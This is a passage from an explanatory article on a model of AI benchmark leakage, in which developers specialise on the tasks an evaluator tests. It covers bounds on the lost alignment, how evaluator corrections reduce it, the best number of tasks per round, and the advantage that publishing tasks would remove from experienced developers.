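The result depends on some generous assumptions. The developer knows every task that matters, and it initially expects the evaluator to test each one as often as society needs it. The proof also gives this initial expectation as much weight as |*F*| observed tasks, or 1,000 in the example. A developer that gave more weight to the tasks it had seen would specialise sooner. But the formula is an upper limit, and real losses may be far smaller. In a simulation with 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, lost alignment stayed at about 0.006 or less over 200 rounds.

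The evaluator can slow or reverse the loss by finding out what its tests leave out. Truong and colleagues suggest using users' reports of failures, checking systematically for neglected languages and skills, and checking whether the ranking changes with the choice of tasks. In their model, each correction moves a share ρ of the test towards a gap. The original bias then shrinks by a factor of (1 − ρ) per round, so with ρ at 0.1 about a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. The developer still learns what the evaluator tests, but the tests increasingly match what society needs. Alignment recovers except for a shortfall that depends on how well the corrections fit the gaps. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not have this effect.

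Faster correction also lets the evaluator use more tasks per round. Truong and colleagues estimate the best number as

*k* = σρ|*F*| / (√(ρ|*F*|) − σ).

If there are 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks and models pass about half of them, σ is 0.5, and the formula gives about 5 tasks per round when ρ is 0.1 and about 10 when ρ is 0.4. A test with 5 tasks has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large to rank models of similar ability. The formula gives so few tasks because it adds the variance of the score to the lost alignment with equal weight. An evaluator that needs a reliable ranking would give noise more weight and accept faster leakage.

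Correction is slow in practice. HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

The model has only one developer, so it doesn't show who would benefit from the leakage. If developers see only the tasks they were tested on, a developer that has entered all 17 rounds knows up to 340 tasks, while a newcomer knows none. The evaluator could publish each round's tasks after scoring, which would give the newcomer the same 340 and tell the experienced developer nothing new.
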